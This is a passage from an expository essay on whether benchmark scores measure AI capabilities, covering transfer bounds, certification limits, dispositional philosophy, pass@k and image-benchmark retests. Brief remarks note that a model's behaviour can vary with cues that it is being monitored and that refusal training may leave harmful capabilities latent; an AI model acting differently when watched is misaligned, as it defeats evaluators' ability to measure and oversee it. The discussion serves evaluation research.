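Adding these up gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the best classifier's two errors. For example, if the benchmark error is 10%, ½*d* is 15 points and λ is 2 points, the target error is at most 27%. If λ were 40 points, the limit would be 65%.

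The term λ can't be measured from the benchmark, because measuring it requires correct answers to target problems. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) also notes that λ typically can't be computed directly. In practice, users of the bound assume that λ is small, which is an assumption about the tasks. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on some people's email and applied to a new user's. The filter should transfer well if people mostly agree about what counts as spam. If the new user disagrees with the others about identical messages, no filter based only on the messages can serve everyone.

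Even when λ is zero, the bound is uninformative if the class of classifiers is too broad. Suppose the task is to judge whether stated sums are correct, and the benchmark contains sums of up to four digits while the target contains six-digit sums. If the class contains two classifiers that agree on all the shorter sums and disagree on all the six-digit ones, *d* takes its maximum value of 2, so the bound allows a target error of 100%. A class that could contain both versions of system B, the sound procedure and the stored table, is likely to have this problem.

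### Certifying a family of tasks

Ben-David and colleagues' bound concerns one benchmark and one target. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, ask how many queries a tester needs to draw conclusions about a family of tasks. They define a task as a distribution over items together with a marking rule. They define a capability as a *functional* over the family, meaning any summary that depends only on how the system's marked results are distributed on each task. Examples include the list of the system's error rates on all the tasks and the highest of those rates. This definition is broader than the dispositional one, which concerns how success changes with a problem's demands.

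The tester can't look inside the system and may choose each query based on earlier answers. A test succeeds if, for every system in some class, its estimate is probably within a chosen margin ε of the true value. Wu and colleagues first show that testing unrelated tasks together doesn't reduce the number of queries needed. In their proof, each of *m* tasks consists of a single item, and the system's error rate on each is slightly above or slightly below 50%, independently of the others. Determining which is true for one task takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε². If the total number of queries is much less than *m*/ε², at least one task receives too few. With 50 such tasks and a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, testing each separately takes about 19,200 queries. Finding only the highest error rate is no easier, since any of the tasks could have it.

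If the tasks overlap, one set of queries can serve them all. The tester chooses a single distribution to draw from and uses importance weights to estimate the error rate on each task. The *chi-squared radius*, *V*, is the largest divergence from this distribution to any of the tasks, when the tester has chosen the distribution that makes this as small as possible. The number of queries that suffices for *m* tasks, with a probability of at least 1 − δ that all the estimates are within the margin, grows in proportion to:

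(1 + *V*) · log(*m*/δ)/ε²

Since a few items may have very large weights, the method splits the results into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages.

If each task draws evenly from a different half of a shared pool of items, drawing from the whole pool gives every task a divergence of 1, however many tasks there are. Going from 10 tasks to 1,000 then raises the requirement only through the logarithm of the number of tasks. Wu and colleagues prove that some families of tasks require this logarithmic growth.

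Two-, three- and four-digit addition are tasks that do not overlap. The best distribution for testing all three gives each a third of the weight, as in the toy benchmark, and has *V* = 2. The factor 1 + *V* is then 3, the number of tasks, so sharing queries between them does not reduce the total needed. But the same distribution also covers every possible mix of the three lengths with a *V* of 2.

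The method also works for an infinite family if every member is close enough, in total variation distance, to some task on a finite list. Wu and colleagues also prove that a broad class of tests cannot avoid the dependence on *V*, but whether any test can avoid it remains open. In every case, the tester must know the family in advance and draw from a distribution whose support covers it.

### Rare failures of a rule

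People who say that a system "can add" often mean that it follows a rule and gets every sum right. Wu and colleagues prove an impossibility result for capabilities like this. In their setup, a system receives *n* bits of input, and a tester must estimate, to within *M*, the number of inputs on which it fails. Each system is a circuit of logic gates, and the limit on its size is at least a modest multiple of *n*.

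In the proof, a fair coin toss selects one of two kinds of system. The first never fails, while the second fails on a randomly placed interval of 2*M* + 1 consecutive inputs and succeeds everywhere else. The second kind is simple to build because it only has to check whether the input lies between two fixed numbers.

With *T* queries, the chance of hitting the interval is at most *T*(2*M* + 1)/2ⁿ. If this bound is at most 1/4, the tester sees only successes at least 3/4 of the time, whichever system is being tested. No estimate is within *M* of both 0 and 2*M* + 1, so in those cases the tester is wrong for at least one of the two systems. The chance of error is therefore at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. This is true even if the tester chooses queries at random or adapts them to earlier answers.

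Forty bits can encode two whole numbers between 0 and 1,048,575. Suppose a system adds every such pair correctly, except when the first number is 524,288 and the second is from 10,000 to 12,000. It fails on 2,001 of about 1.1 trillion pairs. Setting *M* to 1,000 in the theorem shows that even 137 million queries aren't enough to reliably distinguish a system with no failures from one with 2,001 failures in an unknown interval.

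The 2,001 failures are consistent with the law of large numbers because they lower average accuracy by only about two parts in a billion. A user who adds randomly chosen numbers would almost certainly never see one. The failures matter if someone needs a guarantee for every input, or if the target distribution is concentrated on them. For example, an office that always adds numbers in that range to 524,288 would see the system fail every time.

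### Assumptions that reach further

Wu and colleagues give an exception to their impossibility result. A *parity function* computes whether the number of 1s at certain positions in a string of bits is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. So if a tester knows that a system computes some parity function, but not whether it is the right one, each random query has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong one. Twenty such queries would all miss the error about one time in a million.

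The same knowledge also allows conclusions about inputs outside the test's support. Forty queries, each with a single 1 in a different position, show which positions affect the function's output. This determines the output on all 1.1 trillion inputs, including those with many 1s, which the test never sampled. Without that knowledge, the forty answers would be compatible with any behaviour on the other inputs. For the same reason, any inference beyond a benchmark's support needs an assumption of this kind about the system or the tasks.

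Similar results link short inputs to long ones for *transformers*, the type of neural network behind most language models. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, study transformers that store numbers with fixed precision and have no built-in encoding of word positions. They prove that if two of these agree on every string up to a certain length *C*, they agree on all strings. As the pair reads a string, it moves through a series of joint states and can't return to one it has left. The series has a limited length, so if the two disagree on any string, they disagree on one no longer than *C*.

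One of the two transformers can represent the correct rule, and the other can represent the system being tested. If the system disagrees with the rule on at most 1% of random strings up to some length sufficiently greater than *C*, it disagrees on less than 3% of random strings up to any greater length. Measured accuracy therefore guarantees a minimum accuracy on longer problems. But one upper limit on *C* grows exponentially with the size of the network's attention heads, and the other grows quickly with its number of layers. The theorem gives no assurance for tests shorter than *C*, and it does not cover the many commercial language models that encode word positions.

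Relaxing the assumption about precision can remove the guarantee. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) considers transformers whose attention precision can grow with input length. When such transformers have two or more layers, no algorithm can calculate a length beyond which agreement is certain. Such an algorithm could decide whether any polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, which mathematicians have proved no algorithm can do. For fixed precision, Yang and colleagues find that a sufficient length exists but can be exponential in the size of the program the transformer implements.

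Some practical methods rely on less formal assumptions. Garg and colleagues estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data from its confidence. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of benchmark items above it equals the classifier's benchmark accuracy, then use the share of new items above that threshold as their estimate. For example, if a classifier scores 90% on the benchmark, they choose the threshold that 90% of the benchmark items exceed. If 75% of the new items exceed it, they predict 75% accuracy.

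On a range of image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But it fails if a classifier is as confident on the new problems as on the original ones but wrong more often. The paper's impossibility theorem implies that this can happen under some shifts. Detecting it requires correct answers to some of the new problems.

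## Philosophical analysis: capability as a disposition

Any inference from a benchmark to problems outside its support requires an assumption about the system or the problems. Voudouris and colleagues propose that what people need to know is the system's capability, and they argue that a benchmark score does not measure it. Their argument has three premises:

1. A capability is a disposition, as fragility is.
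2. A disposition consists in how a thing's behaviour would vary with its conditions.
3. An average over one sample of conditions does not determine that variation.

They conclude that a benchmark average does not measure a capability.

The premise about averages is the easiest to check, because systems A and B have the same average on the toy benchmark but different success rates at each length. Any three success rates that add up to 270 points give that average. The other two premises are part of a long philosophical debate about dispositions and abilities.

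### From fragility to arithmetic

A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would probably break if someone hit it hard enough. Anyone can see the glass's shape, but its fragility concerns what would happen in conditions that may never arise. Voudouris and colleagues think that mathematical capability has the same structure, since it concerns what a system would do with problems of varying difficulty. They write a disposition as a conditional probability:

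*p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*)

Here *v* is the behaviour of interest, such as giving the correct sum, and *π* stands for the properties of the situation that affect it, such as the number of digits. The relevant properties of the system, which nobody observes directly, are written *θ*. To measure the disposition, testers hold the system fixed, vary *π* and record how often *v* occurs. If they vary a single property, they get a *response curve*, which plots the chance of success against the level of that property. On System A's curve, the success rates for two, three and four digits are 100%, 98% and 72%. Its benchmark score is the average of these rates, weighted by the share of benchmark problems of each length.

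Voudouris and colleagues add three commitments about dispositions. The first is that a disposition has a causal basis, meaning that some property of the thing and some property of its situation jointly cause the behaviour. For the glass, these are its material and the force of the blow. The second is that dispositions come in degrees, and the third is that one can compare two things' dispositions even if nobody has tested them in identical conditions. Voudouris and colleagues cite *Three Theses about Dispositions* (Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, 1982) for these commitments. One of its theses is that dispositions have causal bases, but the other two are that a disposition is distinct from its basis and that it has no causal power of its own.

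The claims that a capability comes in degrees and that systems can be ranked by it therefore need separate support. Both are plausible for the fragility of glasses, which we can rank by the force that breaks them. But system A is better than system B at two-digit sums and worse at four-digit sums, so neither is simply the better adder. Voudouris and colleagues can reply that testers should compare the systems' whole performance curves, or compare the systems at a level of difficulty that matters to the user.

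Their main illustration of what goes wrong with averages is a cup of tea. Suppose that people who know nothing about thermal expansion want to measure its temperature. They dip in eight indicators, including some chocolate, two people's hands and several tubes of unknown liquid with a mark on each. Five of the eight respond; for instance, the chocolate melts or a liquid passes its mark. The testers announce that the tea's temperature is 62.5%. This number correlates with temperature, since hotter tea produces more responses, but it also depends on the choice of indicators. If the testers replaced two of the indicators that didn't respond with ice cubes, the result would rise to 87.5% without the tea getting any hotter.

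### Finks and masks

The idea that abilities resemble dispositions is much older than language models. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle wrote that when we describe people as knowing how to play chess, fish or argue, part of what we mean is that they tend to do these things well. In *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Vetter traces one modern account of abilities to this passage. McKitrick (1999) opens *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* with a remark by Nelson Goodman, another influential writer on the subject, that things are full of threats.

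Philosophers once commonly explained dispositions with a simple conditional: a thing is disposed to give a certain response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, considers this refuted by examples from the philosopher C. B. Martin. Suppose a circuit breaker cuts the current in a live wire when someone touches it, fast enough to prevent electrocution. Until then, the wire is disposed to electrocute people, but the touch removes the disposition. Lewis calls such a disposition *finkish*. The lack of a disposition can be finkish too, as when a device makes a dead wire live the moment somebody touches it.

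Lewis also imagines a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass and will cast a protective spell if anyone strikes it. The glass wouldn't break, but it is physically identical to unprotected glasses from the same production line, so if they are fragile, it is too. Lewis therefore revises the conditional. Roughly, a thing has a disposition if it has an intrinsic property that would, together with the stimulus, cause the response if the thing kept that property for long enough after the stimulus. The protected glass has such a property, although the sorcerer would remove it if the glass were struck.

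A *mask* prevents the response without removing the disposition. Bubble wrap keeps a glass from breaking but leaves it as fragile as before. Lewis is less keen on this category and often prefers to build the exception into the stimulus, so that a poison is something disposed to kill if swallowed without its antidote.

Finks and masks show that a test result is evidence of a disposition but does not define it. A language model might get sums wrong because its software cuts its working short, which would be a mask. A system that retrained itself on each problem before answering could resemble the dead wire, because it would gain the capability only when tested. The second premise still holds if "would vary" refers to the system as it is, without interference. But testers then have to show that the system did not change during the test and that nothing interfered with it.

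### Whether abilities are dispositions

Vetter largely rejects the view that abilities are dispositions. One account holds that an ability is a disposition to do something when one tries to. Her counterexample is a brilliant poet who tries for days to write and fails, but who comes up with poems without trying while washing the dishes. Another account, which Vetter derives from Ryle, holds that an ability is a disposition to succeed in doing something if one does it at all. This works for archery but not for raising an arm, because nobody can raise an arm without succeeding. The account would imply that either every being with an arm has the ability or none does. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, also find that newer versions of the first account share some problems with the older conditional analysis.

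Voudouris and colleagues cite *Are Abilities Dispositions?* in support of their view, which is odd given the paper's conclusion, but Vetter's examples barely weaken their definition. Its condition is that somebody gives the system a problem, not that the system tries or performs the action at all. Voudouris and colleagues can also reply that they are proposing a technical use of "capability", which should be judged by whether it picks out something worth knowing. An office choosing between systems A and B wants to know how their success varies with the length of the sums.

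A rival theory of dispositions poses a more serious problem. In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) argue that conditional analyses face five problems besides finks and masks, one of which is explaining comparisons such as "more fragile". Their alternative, as Vetter describes it in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, links a disposition to a "suitable proportion" of a set of very precise conditionals. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it would break in enough of the relevant cases. A proportion of cases is an average, so if this theory is right, the share of problems that a system solves could measure a capability after all, provided that the problems were the relevant ones.

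The best reply is that somebody would have to justify the choice of cases and the weight of each before calling them "suitable". The equal thirds in the toy benchmark were just its designer's preference. Even a well-justified average would give A and B the same degree of capability and leave out the difference the office cares about. So whether an average can measure a capability depends partly on whether "capability" means an overall degree or the whole response curve. Predicting performance on a different mix of problems requires the curve.

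### Succeeding by trying

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, defend a conditional account of the kind that Vetter criticises, adapted to machine learning. They hold that a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at the task when it "tries". Background conditions include the prompt and the procedure for choosing words. A model "tries" if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, which doesn't imply that the model has intentions.

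The condition is meant to exclude coincidental successes. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything, then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly without doing the addition. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing for this by changing the input in two ways. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, but should stay the same when the change doesn't matter, such as writing "plus" instead of "+". The model that always answers 57 fails the first test. A model told to answer with a random number between 50 and 60 would usually fail the second.

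In the same way, researchers have found coincidences that are less artificial. BERT, an older language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but largely by relying on shortcuts such as word overlap between the sentences. Its performance fell on examples that researchers wrote so that these shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

The version of system B that contains only a stored table of answers is a harder case. It passes both checks on sums of up to four digits, because its answer changes when a number changes but not when the question is reworded. It fails only on longer sums. Harding and Sharadin would say that it lacks a general ability to add but has a *deployment-specific* ability, meaning one that holds where every problem is in the table. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar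 option of attributing a capability to a model only over a stated set of inputs. It contrasts this with a definition by which a model can add if some circuit inside it performs addition, even if that circuit is never active. The stored table can't add by that definition, even where all its answers are right.

The two checks can make a system that errs at random look more accurate than it is. Harding and Sharadin's protocol discards outputs that fail the checks, then measures how often the remaining ones are correct. Suppose an adder slips at random on one answer in ten, and the tester rewords each question once. About 81% of the original answers are correct and come out the same again. A wrong answer comes out the same again only if the adder repeats its slip. The protocol would therefore discard nearly all the errors, and the adder would look almost perfect. But Harding and Sharadin offer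 the checks as only one possible test of trying. A tester could instead judge whether addition best explains the whole pattern of answers, including the slips.

### Capability and propensity

Separating attempts from successes helps explain why a model may fail at something it is capable of. Developers train language models on human preferences to make them refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly leaves the harmful capability in place and makes the model less likely to attempt the task. They admit that their account has trouble with a hypothetical model that no prompt could get to try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability.

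Voudouris and colleagues distinguish capabilities from *propensities*, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. A capability is a disposition that varies with the demands of a problem, such as its number of digits, while a propensity varies with incentives, such as whether the user seems to have a good reason for asking or whether the model has cues that someone is monitoring it. Both have the form *p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*), but with different properties in *π*. A tester measuring a capability therefore has to keep the incentives at a level where the system attempts the problem. Otherwise, a score of zero on dangerous chemistry problems might reflect refusal, ignorance or both.

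*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) instead distinguishes capabilities from propensities by how each affects the chance of success. More of a capability never reduces that chance, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can. In the paper's example, a system chooses between a guaranteed $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless system would take the $500 gamble and an overcautious one would take the guaranteed $10, so success requires a level of risk aversion within an *ideal band*. The paper's model multiplies a rising S-shaped curve by a falling one, which makes success likely only within this band.

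They tested this on preferences for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion and the tendency to give opinions on unfamiliar subjects, prompting models from six families towards either extreme of each. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and combining propensities with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone. The questions were deliberately easy, so that a lack of capability would not hide the effect. The effect may be much smaller on ordinary benchmarks.

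### One success in many attempts

Some researchers use "capability" for something much easier to have than reliable success. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, define it by whether a correct answer lies within the range of answers that a model can produce. If the model has a chance *p* of solving a question in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is:

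1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds, averaged over all the questions. Kim and colleagues typically use 256 attempts, which turn a 2% chance of success on each attempt into a 99.4% chance of at least one success.

Accuracy and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering one question correctly and a 5% chance on another, and further training changes these to 90% and zero. Average accuracy rises from 27.5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Kim and colleagues found a milder version of this in a small mathematics model after reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and a program rewards correct answers. Accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 62.6% to 74.8%. But the trained model never solved 16.7% of the problems that the original model had solved in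 one to four of its 256 attempts. By their definition, the training improved accuracy without improving capability.

Harding and Sharadin object to definitions like this with the example of UNIFORM, a model that chooses every piece of text at random. Such definitions would make UNIFORM capable of almost everything, because it could produce any answer to any question. In a less extreme case, a system answers two-digit addition problems by picking at random from the 179 possible totals (20 to 198). With 256 attempts at each, it would get at least one correct answer on about 76% of the problems.

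Kim and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring the chance of success on a question to exceed a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. The random guesser's chance is 0.56%, so it counts as capable under some of these thresholds but not others. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds instead. Problems below the lower one are practically impossible for the model, and it reliably solves those above the higher one. The paper describes the problems in between, which the model sometimes solves, as the frontier of its learning.

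The any-success definition resembles a view in philosophy. Vetter, in *Dispositions without Conditionals*, proposes that a disposition is closer to a possibility than to a conditional, so that a fragile vase is one that can break easily. The word "easily" excludes UNIFORM, which can produce a correct sum only with great luck. For some purposes, though, a single success is enough. If a computer can check every proposed proof, a mathematician may be happy with one correct proof in 256. Harding and Sharadin accept that people may be concerned about a harmful capability if a model succeeds in even one situation. But an accounts office needs reliability, because it has no quick way to pick the right total out of 256.

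The argument of Voudouris and colleagues applies to pass@k as well as accuracy, because pass@k is also an average over one fixed set of questions. Two systems with the same pass@k on short sums could differ completely on long ones.

### Which properties carry over to new problems

To draw a response curve, testers must choose which properties to vary. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows which features of mathematical problems make them hard for language models, and they regard finding out as the main scientific task. A puzzle that Goodman posed in the 1950s suggests that this will be difficult even with plenty of data.

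Goodman called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give different predictions about emeralds that nobody examines before that date. Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if observed cases give good reason to apply it to new ones. "Green" seems projectible and "grue" doesn't, but the observations alone don't explain why.

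The same can happen with sums. We can define the "quasi-length" of a sum as its number of digits if it has four or fewer, and as two otherwise. Length and quasi-length are the same for every item in the toy benchmark, so system A's results of 100%, 98% and 72% fit both equally well. But we would expect A to score below 72% on six-digit sums if we went by length, and 100% if we went by quasi-length. Quasi-length is also a proper problem property, because anyone can work it out without running A. Although it looks contrived, it would give the right prediction if A's software sent every sum with more than four digits to a calculator.

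Goodman's solution was to prefer predicates that people have often used in successful predictions. This favours describing sums by their length, because longer sums are harder for people and for many language models. But a property's record of predicting how other systems perform is weak evidence about a system that may work differently. Voudouris and colleagues give the better answer that the chosen properties must cause success or failure. Testers can check this by experiment, for example by using sums that need more carries but have the same number of digits.

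Such experiments also take place within the tested range, and the calculator would be used only beyond it. To extend the curve, a tester must try some longer sums or know something about how the system works. Voudouris and colleagues write that measuring dispositions is logically independent of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. That is true of drawing the curve, but extending it to untested levels assumes that the same causes will operate there. Knowledge of the system's internals could be among the best evidence for that assumption.

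### Whether a score "tells us nothing"

The claim that a score "tells us nothing" about problems with different properties is hard to reconcile with the tea example. Voudouris and colleagues accept that the 62.5% correlates with the tea's temperature, which makes it evidence about that temperature. Suppose that 80% of earlier systems that scored at least 90% on short sums also passed a test of long ones, compared with 10% of those that scored lower. If a similar new system scores 92% on short sums, we should be fairly confident that it can do long ones, even if nobody knows why the two go together.

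*Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) reports a small experiment in which researchers trained BERT 100 times on Amazon reviews, changing only the random seed, to produce 100 models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. All the models had similar accuracy on Amazon reviews, but the researchers also scored each one on groups of examples chosen to test eight narrower capabilities. These scores helped to predict the models' accuracy on other kinds of text, especially text less like Amazon reviews. For some capabilities, though, models that did better on the narrow test did worse on other kinds of text.

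The best argument that a benchmark score tells us nothing about performance on problems with unseen properties is that the correlation between them comes from other systems and may not hold for the new one. If a developer trains a system on thousands of short sums because they resemble a benchmark, its score can rise with no improvement on long sums, and the correlation among earlier systems would then be misleading. In practice, though, people usually know something about similar systems, and they can use a score as evidence of performance on unseen problems without treating it as a measurement of that performance.

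### What has the capability

A disposition has to belong to something, and an AI system offers several candidates. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness. Harding and Sharadin would attribute the capability to the model's core mathematical function, which takes in a piece of text and gives a score to each possible next piece. They treat prompts, tools and the procedure for choosing words as background conditions, though they admit that this is largely a convention. As a general rule, they count anything evaluators keep fixed in every test as something that can be part of the model, and they say that very complex additions may create a new model.

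Lewis discusses a similar case in which Willie, a weakling and a pacifist, has a very big brother who would hurt anyone who picked on Willie. Lewis argues that the disposition to hurt these people belongs to the brother, not to Willie, because a disposition depends on the intrinsic properties of the thing that has it. By the same reasoning, a language model that passes its sums to a calculator isn't itself disposed to add. At most, it is disposed to use a calculator well.

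Voudouris and colleagues argue that no single choice of subject is correct for every purpose, so testers can choose one as long as they state their choice. This is their reply to the objection that the approach leaves the model with hardly any capabilities, since the core function doesn't produce an answer until some procedure chooses the words. They compare a fragile glass with the same glass in a protective box. An office buying software wants to know about the whole product, including its calculator. A safety evaluator may want to know about the model without its content filter, in case someone removes the filter. Harding and Sharadin would describe a perfect filter as masking the model's general ability, while the model and filter together lack that ability. A result for one subject may therefore not hold for the other.

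### Whether a failure shows a lack or a mask

The philosopher J. L. Austin described a good golfer who misses a putt. In Vetter's version, a gust of wind carries the ball away, but the golfer is no less able. Language models also fail for reasons that seem unrelated to the capability in question. Harding and Sharadin mention the wording of the prompt, the procedure for choosing words and how software splits text into pieces.

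Harding and Sharadin's definition makes it hard to show that a model can't do something. It requires only a single set of favourable conditions for a capability, so a defender of the model can always say that nobody has found the right prompt yet. If that reply were always acceptable, no failure would count as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

However, a tester can usually check a claim that something is masking a capability by removing the supposed mask. Suppose system A's software limits how much working it can write, and four-digit sums sometimes need more than the limit allows. If that explains its 72% accuracy, accuracy should rise when the tester raises the limit. If it stays at 72%, and other prompts and settings don't help either, a lack of capability becomes the better explanation, though never a certain one. Harding and Sharadin also suggest retraining the model slightly.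 If very little training produces success, the capability was probably there already. The more training it takes, the more likely it is that the training created the capability.

The distinction matters to a user only if the conditions might change. An office whose software always cuts the model's working short will get the wrong totals either way. If the office can change that setting, it needs to know whether doing so would help.

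### Measuring the capability to do arithmetic

Voudouris and colleagues propose four steps for measuring a disposition and illustrate them with multi-step arithmetic problems. The behaviour *v* is giving the correct final answer.

1. **Define the subject.** The tester states exactly which system the measurement is about. This could be a particular version of a model with a fixed prompt, no calculator and a set limit on its working.
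2. **Hypothesise what affects success.** Voudouris and colleagues suggest the number of arithmetic steps, the number of digits and the complexity of the carrying. The hypothesis may be wrong, but stating it allows others to test it. Early makers of thermometers also made progress with mistaken theories of heat.
3. **Put each property on a scale.** The tester counts steps, digits and carries before running the system. If the tester instead rated problems by how often systems failed them, as many statistical models of benchmark results do, it would be circular to explain the failures by the difficulty.
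4. **Map the properties to the chance of success.** The tester varies them systematically and gives the system many problems at each combination of levels, with repeated attempts.

A modest version might use one, two, four and eight steps, numbers with two, four, six and eight digits, and few, some or many carries. That makes 48 combinations, or 2,400 problems at 50 per combination. At an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error for a single combination would be about 8 percentage points either way. A statistical model that fits a smooth surface to all the results could reduce that margin, if its assumptions about the surface's shape were right.

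The result is a table or surface showing how success depends on the three properties. Success might fall suddenly beyond a certain number of steps but only gradually as the numbers get longer, and carries might matter only in long sums. If users want a single figure, the tester can report the largest number of steps at which the system succeeds 90% of the time, for numbers of a stated length. Users can compare this figure with the number of steps in their own problems, which they can't do with a benchmark percentage.

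Such a test would also separate the two versions of system B, because it includes six-digit sums. The tester would still have to predict performance on ten-digit numbers. To find out how far to trust that prediction, the tester could predict the eight-digit results from the shorter sums before running any eight-digit problems, then compare the prediction with the actual results.

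## Retests on new problems and under natural shifts

A tester who predicts the eight-digit results and then runs the eight-digit sums is carrying out a small retest. Researchers have retested published benchmarks by giving the same systems the original items and a second set that nobody used in developing those systems, then comparing the scores. Some second sets replicate the original as closely as researchers can manage. Others come from changes that researchers didn't arrange, such as a new hospital or a later year's exam. A retest needs no theory of how the systems work, but it measures the loss under only one shift, and a third set of problems could produce a larger loss or none.

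### Two rebuilt image benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had spent about ten years raising scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs. Many had chosen their models' settings by which scored best on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to see how much this had inflated the scores.

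They copied the original procedures as closely as they could. The new CIFAR-10 images came from the same larger collection as the old ones, and two of the researchers stood in for the students who had labelled the originals. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and paid online workers to identify which ones showed the intended object. The new sets contained 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

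Every model lost accuracy on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The margin of error on the new sets was about one point, so chance can't explain losses this large.

The better, mostly newer models tended to lose less accuracy on the new tests. If tuning had caused the losses, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most rounds of tuning on the same images. Each extra point on the original CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, compared with 1.1 on ImageNet. The models also stayed in nearly the same order. Recht and colleagues concluded that tuning was an unlikely cause, though they couldn't rule out a penalty that affected every model equally.

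That left a difference between the old images and the new ones. At least ten workers had looked at each ImageNet candidate, and the share who said that it showed the object is its *selection frequency*. From one pool of correctly labelled candidates, the researchers built three versions of the new test:

| How they chose the images | Average change from the original test |
|---|---|
| Highest selection frequencies | +2.1 points |
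| Selection frequency of at least 70% | −3.2 points |
| Frequencies matched to the original test | −11.8 points |

The matched version gave the main result. But a data-cleaning detail that few benchmark users would think to ask about changed accuracy by 14 points.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found that the matching was biased. With so few workers per image, a selection frequency is only a rough estimate. Many Flickr candidates don't show the object clearly, so a high estimate for one of them is often partly luck. Candidates that match the original images on this estimate therefore tend to be less recognisable than the originals. After measuring the frequencies again and correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues attributed all but 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point loss to harder images that the replication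 had included by accident.

### A line from old scores to new ones

In this retest, a model's old score predicted its new one very well, even though the two were far apart. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, investigated how widely this holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to modern neural networks, and scored each one on its original distribution and on a shifted one. They then converted both scores with the *probit transform* and fitted a straight line:

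Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = *u* · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + *v*

The transform Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the mean. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracy can't fall or rise much further.

Any two models are enough to draw a line. In the ImageNet results of Recht and colleagues, AlexNet and PNASNet, an early neural network and a much later one, give *u* ≈ 0.94 and *v* ≈ −0.305. The line then predicts the new scores of models that played no part in drawing it:

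| Model | Original ImageNet | New ImageNet | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 25.3% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | (used for the line) |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | (used for the line) |

The prediction is close even for Fisher vectors, a method from before neural networks became dominant in the field. The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to the untransformed percentages would instead predict a new score of 18.8% for Fisher vectors, more than 5 points too low.

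Miller and colleagues found similarly good fits on several other shifts. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in transformed scores on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 98.4% on satellite photographs from later years than the training data. On CIFAR-10, training for longer, changing the settings or using as little as 1% of the training data moved models along the line but not off it. This regularity is much more useful for prediction than theoretical bounds, which only limit how far apart the two accuracies can be.

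Fitting a line that relates accuracy on the original set to accuracy on the shifted set still requires marking several models' answers on the shifted set. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues avoid this by counting how often two models give the same answer, which doesn't require knowing the correct one. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of models tends to follow a line with the same slope and intercept, so the agreement line can be used to predict accuracy.

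Recht and colleagues suggest how such lines might arise. Suppose, as in NIST's simplest mixed model, that success depends on a model's skill *s* minus an image's difficulty *τ*, here with a chance of Φ(*s* − *τ*). If the difficulties in a test are normally distributed with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the model's accuracy on that test is:

Φ((*s* − *μ*)/√(*σ*² + 1))

The probit transform removes the outer Φ, leaving a value that rises linearly with skill. This holds for both tests, so the transformed score on one is a linear function of the transformed score on the other. If the difficulties are equally spread in both tests, the slope is 1 and the intercept depends only on how much harder the second test is on average.

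The explanation assumes that a single number describes each model, which isn't true of systems A and B. They tie on the toy benchmark, so any such line would predict the same accuracy for both on six-digit sums.

### Equal scores that come apart

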